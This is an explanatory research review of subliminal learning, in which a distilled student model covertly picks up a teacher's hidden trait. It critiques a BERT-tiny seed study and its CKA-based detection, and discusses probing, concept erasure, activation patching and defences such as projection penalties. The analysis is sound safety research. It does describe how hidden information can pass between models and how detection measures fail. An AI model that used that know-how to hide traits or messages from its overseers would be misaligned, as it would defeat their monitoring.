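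Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT represents gender redundantly, so there may be no single gender subspace. But the 98.7% accuracy doesn't require separate copies of the information. Removing a filter can leave much of the difference between the class averages in place, as in the two-neuron example, and a new probe can use what is left. Removing that difference itself lowered accuracy to 58.6%.

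Okatan and colleagues obtain their trait direction from logistic regression. Even if a probe along that direction is highly accurate, the trait could also be readable from the other 127 dimensions. A penalty on the student's projection onto the direction, one of the defences they try, therefore might not remove the trait.

The results for the second property depended on which subspace they removed. Removing the gender direction with LEACE raised the error rate for profession only slightly, from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing the profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace has to distinguish 28 professions, so it has enough dimensions to encode gender too, while a single gender direction can't contain much information about profession. Before calling a task and a trait separate, a researcher should therefore test the trait after removing the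 task's subspace, and the task after removing the trait's.

In a second experiment, on the speech model HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues found the speaker subspace using 40 speakers who did not appear in the other two datasets. After LEACE, probes still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they instead found the subspace from the same data they used to train the probes, accuracy outside it fell to 2.7%, which would have looked like perfect removal.

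Using more speakers helped only when the subspace was also much larger. With 1,172 speakers and 40 dimensions, speaker-identification accuracy outside the subspace was 39.7%. It fell to 6.9% when the subspace had 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, but at that size a probe could identify about 70% of speech sounds from the "speaker" subspace. After further training on professions, BERT's gender label could still be predicted with 68.5% accuracy outside the LEACE subspace, even though a two-class trait should be easier to capture because new data don't introduce new classes.

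### Removing the trait from a running model

None of this shows that the model uses the trait. Testing that requires changing the activations, running the rest of the network, and looking at the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer activations, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

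Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
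| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Broad parts of speech are the clearest example of information that BERT uses, because removing them lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. A probe could find phrase starts 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing phrase boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers.

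They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. The result for phrase ends also depends on the inputs. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%.

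The random control is essential for grammatical relations because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, which would severely damage almost any model. Random removal did nearly as much damage. LEACE would be a cleaner test because it removes at most one direction fewer than the number of classes, or 40 for these 41 relations.

Elazar and colleagues used another control to check whether INLP had also removed unrelated information. They gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Retraining alone raises accuracy by 3 or 4 points, which makes small differences from the original 94% hard to interpret.

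Removing a random subspace can change the activations by a different amount than removing a trait subspace of the same dimension. In a layer with 128 neurons, a random direction contains on average 1/128 of the total variance, or 0.8%. If a trait direction contains 10%, removing it changes the activations much more, which alone could explain a larger effect on the output. A stricter control would remove directions with the same variance as the trait direction, or directions that encode a different property that is equally easy to read.

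It also helps to check that the model keeps its other abilities after the subspace is removed. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) studied robot-control models that take images and instructions as input. At one layer, the researchers removed the four-dimensional subspace that a probe used to identify the robot's basic movements. On a test of adapting to new tasks from a few examples, the score was 0.30 lower than after removing a random subspace (averaged over ten random subspaces). On familiar tasks, the robot's success rate fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so the removal had not broken the model as a whole.

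High probe accuracy doesn't predict whether such an edit will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on both images and text. Probes on the full activations were almost perfect at every layer in both models. Intervening on a single direction at the fifth layer worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither a single direction nor a larger subspace had a selective effect. A probe restricted to one direction in BAGEL nevertheless scored 0.73.

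The students in Okatan and colleagues' study have no output for the secret label, so there is little to measure when testing whether they use it. A preference such as a love of owls is easier to test because it appears in the model's answers. Researchers can remove the direction from the activations or add it as a steering vector.

### Edits that work through an inactive pathway

Activation patching is a more targeted edit. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the trait, then replaces one input's activation along the chosen direction with the other's. If the output changes accordingly, this suggests that the model represents the trait along that direction.

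Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the first of two neurons equals the trait label *s*, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron would affect the output, but it is 0 for every real input. The model therefore doesn't use the trait.

Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from an input with *s* = +1 into an input with *s* = −1 changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, and the output changes as if the model had used the trait. Makelov and colleagues call this a *dormant parallel pathway*. In the unedited model, nothing connects the first neuron, which encodes the trait, to the second, which affects the output.

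Removing the direction causes the same problem, since it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). A random control wouldn't reveal it, because a random direction in a wide layer has little weight on either neuron and so barely activates the second.

In this example, patching each neuron separately reveals the problem. Patching the first has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching the second has no effect because its value is 0 for both inputs. More generally, a researcher can split the direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, then patch only the second part. The effect should remain if the pathway is real.

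Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching needs further evidence, not that it is unsuitable for interpreting models. A direction with an inactive part can still correctly identify something the model uses, so an inactive part alone is not a reason to reject the direction. If both neurons equal *s* and later layers read only the second, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The change to the first neuron has no effect, but the second neuron takes a value that it has for real inputs, and patching the second neuron alone gives the same output.

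### Removing a transferred preference by editing one output row

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, applied a removal test to a trait that a student had acquired from its teacher, a preference for one token such as "seven". The student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but Madl left the preferred token out of the training loss. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the student's probability for that token on ordinary prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

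The model's output matrix has one row of weights per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final activations. The row for "seven" points in a similar direction to the rows for "eight", "nine" and "six", so training that raises the logits of those tokens also raises the logit of "seven".

Madl tested this by making the preferred token's row orthogonal to the rows of its closest neighbours. The token's probability fell below 0.001. Making the row orthogonal to a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. The targeted edit didn't change how well the model predicted ordinary text, and when training had included the preferred token, the student still gave it a probability of 0.93. The result held for five teacher seeds and eight tokens. In a test with one token in Pythia-6.9B, the targeted edit lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004, and the random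 edit left it at 0.54.

However, the targeted edit also shortens the row, which could by itself lower the token's probability. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a small random subspace contains little of the row's length. Madl acknowledges the shortening and reports other experiments that avoid it. In one, Madl left the row unchanged and excluded the neighbours from the training loss as well. Excluding 100 neighbours lowered the student's probability for the token from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding 100 equally common random tokens left it at 0.49.

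In another experiment, Madl trained a student to give extra probability to the neighbours, without using a teacher that had the preference. The student's probability for the excluded token rose to as much as 0.13. When random tokens were raised by the same amount instead, the excluded token's probability stayed at or below 0.0002. This supports the explanation, although 0.13 is well below the original 0.5.

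The output rows are needed for the preference to show, but training can store it elsewhere. When Madl froze the output matrix and trained only the rest of the student, the probability still reached 0.54. Training had changed the final activations, and the unchanged rows turned that change into a preference for "seven".

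## What did the study that combined the two measurements find?

Okatan and colleagues found that a linear probe could read a secret label more accurately from students that started as copies of their teacher than from students that started with fresh random weights. All the students were similar to the teacher by global CKA, but the students that started as copies were much more similar to the teacher along its trait direction than the others were.

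They are interested in security. An aircraft might run several similar models, such as one for perception and one for guidance, and they worry that one could pass hidden information to another while both do their official jobs correctly.

### Sentences with a public and a private label

Instead of real text, they generated artificial sentences of the form "*a* *b* then *c* ; report status", where *a*, *b* and *c* are random draws from a vocabulary of ten tokens. The *public label* is the task. It is 1 if *a* and *b* are the same token and 0 if they aren't. The *private label* is the trait:

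(hash(*a* + *c*) + |*b*|) mod 2

Here *a* + *c* is the two tokens joined, and the hash turns them into an arbitrary whole number. |*b*| appears to be the number of characters in *b*. The label is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.

Suppose the vocabulary includes "red" and "blue", and the hash of "redblue" is even. The sentence "red red then blue" has a public label of 1, because its first two tokens match. Its private label is also 1, because an even number plus 3 is odd. Changing the second token to "blue" makes both labels 0.

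The public label follows a simple rule, but the private label mostly doesn't, because similar tokens don't have similar hashes. A network has to memorize whether the hash is odd or even for each of the 100 possible pairs of *a* and *c*, then flip the answer whenever *b* has an odd number of characters.

They used 70% of the sentences for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They also generated a second dataset in the same way from a different random seed.

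### One teacher and five students

The teacher is BERT-tiny with two linear output layers, one for each label. Both layers read the same summary vector of 128 numbers. Okatan and colleagues trained the teacher for 15 passes through the data on the sum of the two labels' losses, so the private and public labels counted equally.

A probe on the teacher's summary vectors predicted the private label correctly 71.9% of the time (τ = 0.219), so the teacher learned the label only partly, or at least didn't encode it in a fully readable form. The researchers regard this result as confirmation that the teacher encodes the trait.

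The students have the same architecture but only the public output layer, and they never see the labels themselves. Training minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the student's public probabilities and the teacher's:

*L*_KD = *T*² · *D*_KL(softmax(*y*ₛ/*T*) ‖ softmax(*y*ₜ/*T*))

Here *y*ₛ and *y*ₜ are the student's and teacher's public logits. *T* is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. They set it to 1, so it has no effect. (The paper writes the temperature as τ, the symbol it also uses for leakage.)

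The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the teacher gives the student just one number per sentence. A student with fresh weights can learn about its teacher only from how that number varies between sentences.

The other students start as copies of the trained teacher, including its public output layer, so they already encode the trait before distillation. The paper uses both "same-base" and "same-seed" for these students. Okatan and colleagues distilled one copy and one fresh student on the original dataset, and another of each on the second dataset. They also distilled a fifth student, a fresh one with a different seed, on the original dataset.

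They then measured each student's leakage with a logistic regression probe, before and after correcting for the teacher's public logits. For subspace CKA, they projected both models onto the single trait direction they found in the teacher. All results are for validation sentences.

### Leakage and similarity

| Student | Global CKA | Subspace CKA | τ | τ_resid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, original data | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 | 0.235 |
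| Copy, second dataset | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Fresh seed 1, original data | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Fresh seed 2, original data | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.131 |
| Fresh seed, second dataset | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 | 0.198 |

The paper reports these results in two tables, and the values for students that appear in both differ by amounts too small to matter. For the copy on the original data, τ_resid is 0.235 in one table and 0.236 in the other. For the first fresh seed, τ is 0.120 or 0.121, and τ_resid is 0.120 or 0.118.

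On the original data, the probe was correct about 74% of the time for the copy, and 62% and 63% of the time for the two fresh students. The copy had about the same leakage as the teacher, while the fresh students had 55% and 61% as much.

Okatan and colleagues give 95% intervals for these three students:

| Student | τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, original data | 0.236 | 0.203 to 0.268 |
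| Fresh seed 1, original data | 0.120 | 0.090 to 0.154 |
| Fresh seed 2, original data | 0.133 | 0.093 to 0.170 |

The copy's interval doesn't overlap with either of the others, so the choice of validation sentences is unlikely to explain the gap. The copy's τ_resid has almost the same interval, 0.204 to 0.267. None of the intervals includes 0, although the paper describes the fresh students' leakage as collapsing to chance. The paper gives no intervals for the two students distilled on the second dataset.

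They also don't state how many sentences they generated. The widths of the intervals suggest that they tested the probes on very roughly 600 to 900 sentences. If that was the whole validation set, they generated about 4,000 to 6,000 in total. Ten tokens in three positions allow only 1,000 different sentences, so most would have appeared several times.

### The effect of changing the data

Distilling on the second dataset made little difference to the copies. Subspace CKA was 0.608 instead of 0.630, and τ was 0.218 instead of 0.236. Okatan and colleagues conclude that a shared starting point matters more than shared data.

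It made more difference to the fresh students. τ was 0.200, compared with 0.120 for the first fresh seed on the original data, and global CKA was 0.974, compared with 0.845. Subspace CKA was almost the same, at 0.248 and 0.241. The paper's headline range for fresh students, 0.12 to 0.13, leaves out the τ of 0.200.

They attribute the high global CKA to distillation. Every student learns to reproduce the teacher's public outputs, which makes its representations similar to the teacher's overall, even if it started from unrelated weights. They think this similarity doesn't extend to the trait direction.

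The two students distilled on the second dataset have almost the same global CKA score, 0.975 for the copy and 0.974 for the fresh student, but their subspace CKA scores are 0.608 and 0.248, a difference that global CKA alone would have missed. Despite this difference, their leakage was similar, at 0.218 for the copy and 0.200 for the fresh student.

Differences in how well the students learned the public task can't easily explain the results, because every student gave the same public answer as the teacher on every validation sentence after every pass through the training data. A student that always answered "different" would have matched a perfect teacher only about 90% of the time, assuming all ten tokens were equally common.

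### Penalizing the trait direction

Okatan and colleagues then tried to reduce the copy's leakage by adding a *projection penalty* to the distillation loss:

*L*_proj = α · 𝔼‖*U*ᵀ CLSₛ‖²

CLSₛ is the student's summary vector, *U* is the trait direction from the teacher, and 𝔼 is the average over sentences. With only one direction, *U*ᵀ CLSₛ is a single score for each sentence. The study used α = 0.01, so the penalty is one hundredth of the average squared score. Squaring makes the penalty fall mostly on large scores. A sentence with a score of 3 contributes 0.09, while one with a score of 0.5 contributes 0.0025.

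A student can reduce this penalty without hiding the trait. Halving every score would cut the penalty by 75% but leave subspace CKA unchanged, and a new probe could compensate by doubling its weight. The penalty lowers subspace CKA only if it changes the pattern of scores across sentences.

It did so to a small extent:

| Measurement | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace CKA | 0.630 | 0.541 |
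| τ | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| τ_resid | 0.236 | 0.214 |

The student still matched all of the teacher's public answers. Its probe accuracy fell from 73.6% to 71.2%, which is within the original interval. The study reports no other values of α, so it isn't clear whether a stronger penalty would reduce leakage further or start to harm the public task.

The paper also describes two other defences. *Adversarial gradient reversal* trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the private label from the student's summary vector. The method reverses the sign of the discriminator's error signal as it passes back into the student, so the student's weights change to make the discriminator's predictions worse.

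*Right-for-the-wrong-reasons regularization* pushes the student's gradients to be perpendicular to the trait directions. The gradients measure how sensitive the student is to small changes, so this is meant to keep the student from relying on those directions for its public answers.

Okatan and colleagues write that all three defences reduce leakage and, in the introduction, that it falls to "null levels". They also say that gradient reversal suppresses the trait more strongly than the projection penalty but needs more computation and makes training less stable, and that the third defence is sensitive to its settings. They give no figures for gradient reversal or the third defence, and the projection penalty left about 90% of the leakage.

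### Their conclusions and advice

Okatan and colleagues conclude that a shared initialization determines whether a hidden trait passes between models, because it aligns the student with the teacher in the trait subspace. They consider global CKA an unreliable measure of this risk, since it can be above 0.9 even for students with much less leakage.

The study calls the resistance of independently initialized models to transfer "seed-induced uniqueness" and presents it as good news for security. If transfer depends on initialization and not only on architecture, developers can reduce the risk by changing a seed instead of using different architectures.

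They therefore advise developers to:

- train models that will work together from independent seeds;
- monitor subspace CKA when they add a model to a system;
- apply the projection penalty when they have access to the teacher's internals.

They propose subspace CKA as an acceptance test for combining aircraft software modules, before authorities certify the system for flight. They would also like to run the check automatically whenever developers update a model. The test needs inputs labelled for the trait, so it can only check for a trait that someone already suspects.

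The researchers say future work should test whether the results hold for larger models and natural text. They also suggest probes that can detect nonlinear encodings, and defences for federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data.

### A companion experiment and a later citation

Okatan, an undergraduate at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, also presented the results on a student poster, along with a second experiment on random seeds. That experiment used autoencoders, networks in which an encoder turns text into activations and a decoder turns them back into text. The autoencoders had the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

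A decoder paired with its own encoder reproduced 86% to 92% of sequences exactly and got 98% to 99% of tokens right. With an encoder from another seed, it reproduced no sequence exactly, and its token accuracy fell to chance.

The second encoder's activations still contain the text, since that encoder's own decoder can recover it. The mismatched decoder fails because it is fitted to different coordinates. That difference can also lower a shared-basis CKA score.

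Okatan proposes using the mismatch for authentication, with the matching decoder as a kind of key. One weakness, which Okatan acknowledges in the poster, is that someone might train an adapter to translate between the two sets of coordinates.

Okatan and colleagues posted the paper on subliminal transfer on 2 November 2025 and had not posted a revision by February 2026. They say their code and data are on GitHub.

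Madl cites the study as support for the idea that trait transfer depends on initialization, but notes that it used a small model and synthetic text. Madl's measure, coverage, is the cosine between the student's first weight update and the overall change that training made to the teacher's weights. Coverage can be computed before the student is trained, whereas the seed study used subspace CKA to compare activations after distillation.

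## Do the results show that alignment in the trait subspace governs transfer?

A student copied from the teacher leaks more of the private label than fresh students distilled on the same sentences, but the results don't show that alignment in the trait subspace is the reason. Global CKA predicts the five students' leakage about as well, the copies already had the trait before distillation, and a probe using only the words in the sentences could reach scores similar to the fresh students'.

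### Comparing the five students

The best evidence for the claim comes from the three students distilled on the original data. The copy's leakage and subspace CKA are both clearly higher than those of either fresh student, and its leakage interval does not overlap theirs.

But the copy has the highest global CKA of the three as well, so either measure could account for its lead. Telling them apart requires students that match on one measure and differ on the other. Subtracting the published figures gives two such pairs:

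| Pair | Difference in global CKA | Difference in subspace CKA | Difference in τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and fresh student, both on the second dataset | 0.001 | 0.360 | 0.018 |
| Fresh students on the second dataset and on the original (seed 1) | 0.129 | 0.007 | 0.080 |

If subspace alignment governed leakage, the first pair should differ much more in leakage than the second. The opposite happened.

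Okatan and colleagues write that subspace CKA "predicts leakage more reliably than global CKA in our study", but they don't report a correlation for either measure. The correlations with leakage across the five students, calculated from their tables, are about 0.90 for global CKA and 0.83 for subspace CKA. Global CKA also ranks the students in the same order as leakage. Subspace CKA swaps the two fresh students on the original data, though their leakage is too similar for their order to mean much.

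Five students are far too few to show that global CKA is the better measure. With the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.99, and for the second from −0.21 to 0.99. If the true correlations were 0.90 and 0.83, distinguishing them reliably would take roughly 120 students. The data therefore neither favour the subspace measure nor rule it out.

The answer depends heavily on the fresh student with leakage of 0.200. The paper gives no interval for it, but one as wide as the others would run from about 0.165 to 0.235, which includes the leakage of the copy on the same data. The student might have leaked more because of the second dataset or its own random weights, and one student per condition is too few to tell which.

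Random weights alone can noticeably change a probe's score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that process recordings of brain activity, fitted probes to untrained networks. Scores for two random draws of the same architecture differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. The 0.080 gap between the two fresh students is within that range, though those networks are very different from BERT-tiny.

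The paper's wording hides the problem. It describes even the leakage of 0.200 as "chance-level", although it defines chance as 0 and counts the copy on the same data, at 0.218, as having high leakage.

### Copies that already had the trait

Before distillation, a copied student has the same activations as the teacher, so its subspace CKA is exactly 1 and its leakage is 0.219, the same as the teacher's. It also gives the same probabilities as the teacher for every sentence, so the distillation loss is zero on any dataset, and the copy has nothing new to learn from the second dataset either.

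The copies did change, though, probably because of dropout, which BERT models use by default during training, or weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Either would disturb the student slightly, and the loss would then pull its public answers back towards the teacher's.

These changes fit the claim poorly. Subspace CKA fell from 1 to 0.630 on the original data, while leakage went from 0.219 to 0.236. On the second dataset, subspace CKA fell to 0.608 and leakage was 0.218. By this measure, the copies lost more than a third of their alignment with no detectable loss of leakage. Adding the teacher, compared with itself, as a sixth data point lowers the correlation between subspace CKA and leakage to 0.72, while the correlation for global CKA is 0.91.

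The simplest explanation is that the copies kept a trait they already had, because nothing in their training favored removing it. This matters because a developer might copy a trained model, delete the output layer for a secret label, train the copy further on the public task, and wrongly assume that the secret information is gone.

But keeping a trait is different from acquiring one. In the language-model experiments of Cloud and colleagues, the student was a copy of the original model from before anyone told the teacher to love owls. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used the same arrangement with small networks, starting the student from the teacher's initial, untrained weights. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained the student on random noise to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do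 with digits. The student then classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have acquired that ability during distillation, because it didn't have it at the start.

The seed study doesn't test the effect of sharing only an initialization, because its copies share the teacher's trained weights and its fresh students share none.

The copies may also have benefited from pretraining. The paper describes the teacher's training as fine-tuning, which normally starts from a model already trained on a large body of text. If the teacher started from the pretrained version of BERT-tiny, its copies inherited that pretraining and the fresh students didn't. Some of the difference in leakage could then come from the copies' generally better representations of words.

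### The effect of the penalty

The projection penalty is the study's only direct attempt to change alignment that has a reported result. It lowered the copy's subspace CKA by 0.089 and its leakage by 0.024.

The new leakage is still within the unpenalized copy's interval, but this doesn't prove that the penalty had no effect. If the researchers scored both students on the same sentences, a sentence-by-sentence test of the difference could be more sensitive, because some of the sampling error would cancel out. They report no such test, and only one training run with the penalty.

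The drop in leakage is also about the size the claim would predict. Leakage rises by about 0.30 for each unit of subspace CKA between the first fresh student and the copy on the original data, so a fall of 0.089 in subspace CKA should lower leakage by about 0.027. The result is therefore consistent with the claim, but also with no effect. Okatan and colleagues don't give the penalized student's global CKA, which may have fallen too.

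### What a probe can learn from the words alone

The private label depends only on the three words in the sentence, which are part of every student's input. A student can learn to represent those words without a teacher, and a probe can use them to predict the label.

Suppose the first word is "red" and the hash happens to be odd for seven of the ten possible third words. A probe that detects only "red" can then predict the hash's parity for 70% of those sentences. Other first and third words have similar accidental patterns because each appears in only ten pairs.

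How much this helps depends on the lengths of the words in the vocabulary, which Okatan and colleagues don't list. If all ten words have an even number of letters, the second word never flips the label. By a rough calculation, a linear probe that can identify the first and third words would then be right about 68% of the time for a typical hash, giving a τ of 0.18 without any trait. If five words have even lengths and five have odd, the flips cancel nearly all of this advantage, and accuracy drops to about 54%.

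A probe can also memorize labels for whole sentences. If the dataset had 4,000 to 6,000 examples, as the intervals suggest, the training split would have included 94% to 98% of the 1,000 possible sentences. Most validation examples would then repeat training sentences.

With 128 numbers per sentence, a linear probe can memorize 1,000 random labels well enough to beat guessing, though not perfectly. If all 128 numbers vary in usefully different ways, it would get about 65% of the labels right, for a τ of 0.15. If the researchers fitted and scored the probe on the same validation sentences, which the paper doesn't rule out, memorization could bring accuracy to roughly 70–74%.

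These estimates are probably too high, because a trained network's activations often vary mainly along a few directions and regularization makes memorizing harder. Still, the fresh students' leakage was between 0.12 and 0.20, so words and memorization could explain most or all of it. They may also explain most of the teacher's 71.9% accuracy.

If an untrained network also scored about 0.12, then 0.12 would be the right baseline, and the paper would be right that the fresh students on the original data learned nothing about the trait. But the student with leakage of 0.200 would still need an explanation, and the copy's leakage above the baseline would be only about half of what the paper reports.

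Three other details of the labels need checking:

- **Class balance.** The hash is random, so one private label may be more common than the other. If all the words have even lengths, always guessing the more common label would be right about 54% of the time on average. This could explain a τ of 0.04, but not 0.12.
- **Matching words.** The first two words match in only 10% of sentences. Even if every matching sentence had the same private label, and the labels were otherwise balanced, the public label could predict the private one only 55% of the time. This is another reason why correcting for the public task changed so little.
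- **The hash.** Python's built-in hash function gives different results for text each time the program starts, unless the user fixes a separate setting. Setting the random seed in PyTorch, the software that trained these models, doesn't fix it.

If the study created the second dataset with Python's function in a separate run, that dataset would have a different private label, which the teacher never learned. The copy and the fresh student would both have to rely on the words, which would explain why they scored almost the same. The paper does not report that this happened, but anyone with the released code and the original labels could check.

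### Controls that would separate these explanations

A powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting whether a language model has seen a test in advance, therefore requires two controls: a probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, and the best classifier a researcher can build from surface differences between the inputs. For the seed study, the second control would be a classifier that sees only the three words.

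An untrained BERT-tiny would provide another baseline. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows why such a baseline can matter. It probed a molecule-design network for properties such as drug-likeness, then ran the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network's probe scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had worked, but the probes couldn't detect what it had learned.

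Comparing probes with a random baseline can also support a claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160M, encodes where places are. Probes on the trained model's final layers beat the random baseline by about 25 standard deviations. A similar result for the fresh students would be good evidence that they encode more than the words.

It still wouldn't show that the extra information came from the teacher's trait. A student has to compare the first two words to get the public label right, and learning to do this could make those words easier to read. The best control is a second teacher, with the same starting weights, that learns only the public label. A fresh student of this teacher would learn the same task without any exposure to the trait. If it also scored 0.12, the trait would have played no part in the original fresh students'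 scores.

### Whether a shared direction is the right test

Even if the fresh students did acquire the trait, the study's subspace CKA could fail to detect it. It scores every student along the teacher's trait direction, and nothing makes a fresh student encode the trait along that direction. Rotating a fresh student's activations would change this score but not τ, because a newly fitted probe would rotate with them. The score therefore can't be what determines τ.

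The best reply is that some receivers can't fit a new probe. Suppose one module in an aircraft sends its activations to another, which reads them with a fixed decoder. The receiver can use the information only if it is in the coordinates that the decoder reads, so the shared direction is the right place to look.

A fixed decoder can fail badly on another model's activations. *Keys in the Weights* (Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that an autoencoder's decoder recovered only about 1% of the characters when the activations came from a model with a different seed.

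But this reply requires a different measure of leakage. In the seed study, the researchers fitted a new probe to each student using the correct private labels, as an attacker might train an adapter. The study therefore measures alignment for a receiver with a fixed decoder, but leakage for a receiver that can learn a new decoder.

The teacher's private output layer is already a suitable fixed decoder. The researchers could attach it to each student and count how many private labels the layer predicts correctly. If the layer worked on the copies and failed on the fresh students, independent seeds would protect against receivers that use the teacher's decoder. They might not protect against someone who can collect labelled examples and train a probe.

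### An experiment that would decide the question

A better experiment would use the same kind of sentences with a larger vocabulary. With 40 words, there are 64,000 possible sentences and 1,600 pairs of first and third words. The teacher would train on all pairs until a probe could read the private label almost perfectly. For each student, the researchers would fit the probe on half the pairs and test it on the other half.

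Splitting by pairs removes both shortcuts described above. The hash gives unrelated results for different pairs, so neither recognizing the words nor memorizing earlier sentences helps with a pair the probe hasn't seen. The probe can succeed only if the network represents something about the label itself. With 800 test pairs, the standard error of its accuracy would be under 2 percentage points.

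The students should start from the weights the teacher had before it learned either label, so that they have no trait to keep. To vary how much of the initialization they share, the researchers could add random noise to the starting weights, as Chauhan and Shah did at 16 levels, from none to enough to make the two networks effectively independent. Ten students per level would give 160, more than the 120 or so needed to separate the two correlations. BERT-tiny is small enough to make training that many students practical.

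Each student of the original teacher should have a control student with the same starting weights, whose teacher learned only the public label. The difference between their probe scores would measure how much of the trait the original teacher's student acquired. If this difference is zero even with identical starting weights, the public outputs don't transmit the trait, and the experiment needs a teacher with more outputs.

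The researchers would then test how well global CKA and subspace CKA each predict acquisition, computing subspace CKA with both the teacher's direction and each student's own. They should compare students at the same noise level. Otherwise, both measures could predict acquisition only because both fall as the starting weights diverge.

Finding out which shared weights matter would also help. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, replaced one part of a student's starting weights at a time and repeated each test with 20 seeds. Students could still learn from the teacher when all their hidden layers had new random weights, as long as their output layers matched the teacher's and the teacher had enough outputs to imitate. In the seed study, only the copies shared the teacher's public output layer, so that layer could also have caused the difference between the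 copies and the fresh students.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that alignment causes transfer, because acquiring the trait may make a student more aligned with its teacher. To test for a cause, the researchers have to intervene during training.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran such a test on digit classifiers. At each training step, they calculated the weight change that would better imitate the teacher and the one that would improve digit recognition, which was the trait. Whenever the two pointed partly in the same direction, they removed the shared part from the update. Over 100 seeds, the students' average accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, almost exactly chance, but the students still imitated the teacher about as well as before.

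That intervention acts on the weight updates. To test the claim about the trait subspace, the researchers would have to control the activations instead. They could penalize subspace CKA, which here is the squared correlation between the student's and teacher's scores along the teacher's trait direction, strongly enough to bring it close to zero. A control group would get the same penalty along another direction with the same variance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes this kind of test on a single direction and reports that one vector was both necessary and sufficient for a language model to pick up a love of cats from computer code.

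If the penalty on the trait direction stopped students from acquiring the trait, and the control penalty didn't, alignment in that subspace would be necessary for transfer. If a newly fitted probe could still read the trait but the teacher's private output layer couldn't, alignment would matter only to a receiver that uses that layer. If both could still read it, the claim that alignment governs transfer would be wrong.

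## What do other studies of subliminal learning say about alignment and transfer?

Other studies support different parts of the claim that alignment governs transfer. In small digit classifiers, the overall similarity between teacher and student predicts how much the student learns. In language models, training shifts the student's activations in a specific direction that the student shares with the teacher. The rest of the evidence, including the main theorem about subliminal learning, concerns the models' weights or answers and doesn't compare their activations.

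### Learning digits from noise

The digit experiment by Chauhan and Shah avoids the main weakness of the seed study, because their student starts from the teacher's untrained weights and has no trait to keep. Both networks have two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The teacher is trained only on its ten digit logits, and the student learns to match only the teacher's three auxiliary logits on random noise.

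Each auxiliary logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the second hidden layer. The teacher's training doesn't change the weights in that sum, but it does change the hidden layers that feed into it. To match the auxiliary logits, the student has to change its own hidden layers in a similar way. These changes make its untrained digit outputs useful.

Chauhan and Shah added increasing amounts of noise to the starting weights to vary how much the two models shared. At each of the 16 noise levels, they computed global CKA between the models' second hidden layers on 10,000 digit images. CKA fell from 0.96 as they added noise, and the student's accuracy fell with it (correlation 0.98). The midpoint of the decline was at a CKA of about 0.85, and transfer stopped below about 0.70.

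In another experiment, they kept the starting weights identical and changed the teacher's learning rate, which controls how far its weights move at each training step:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

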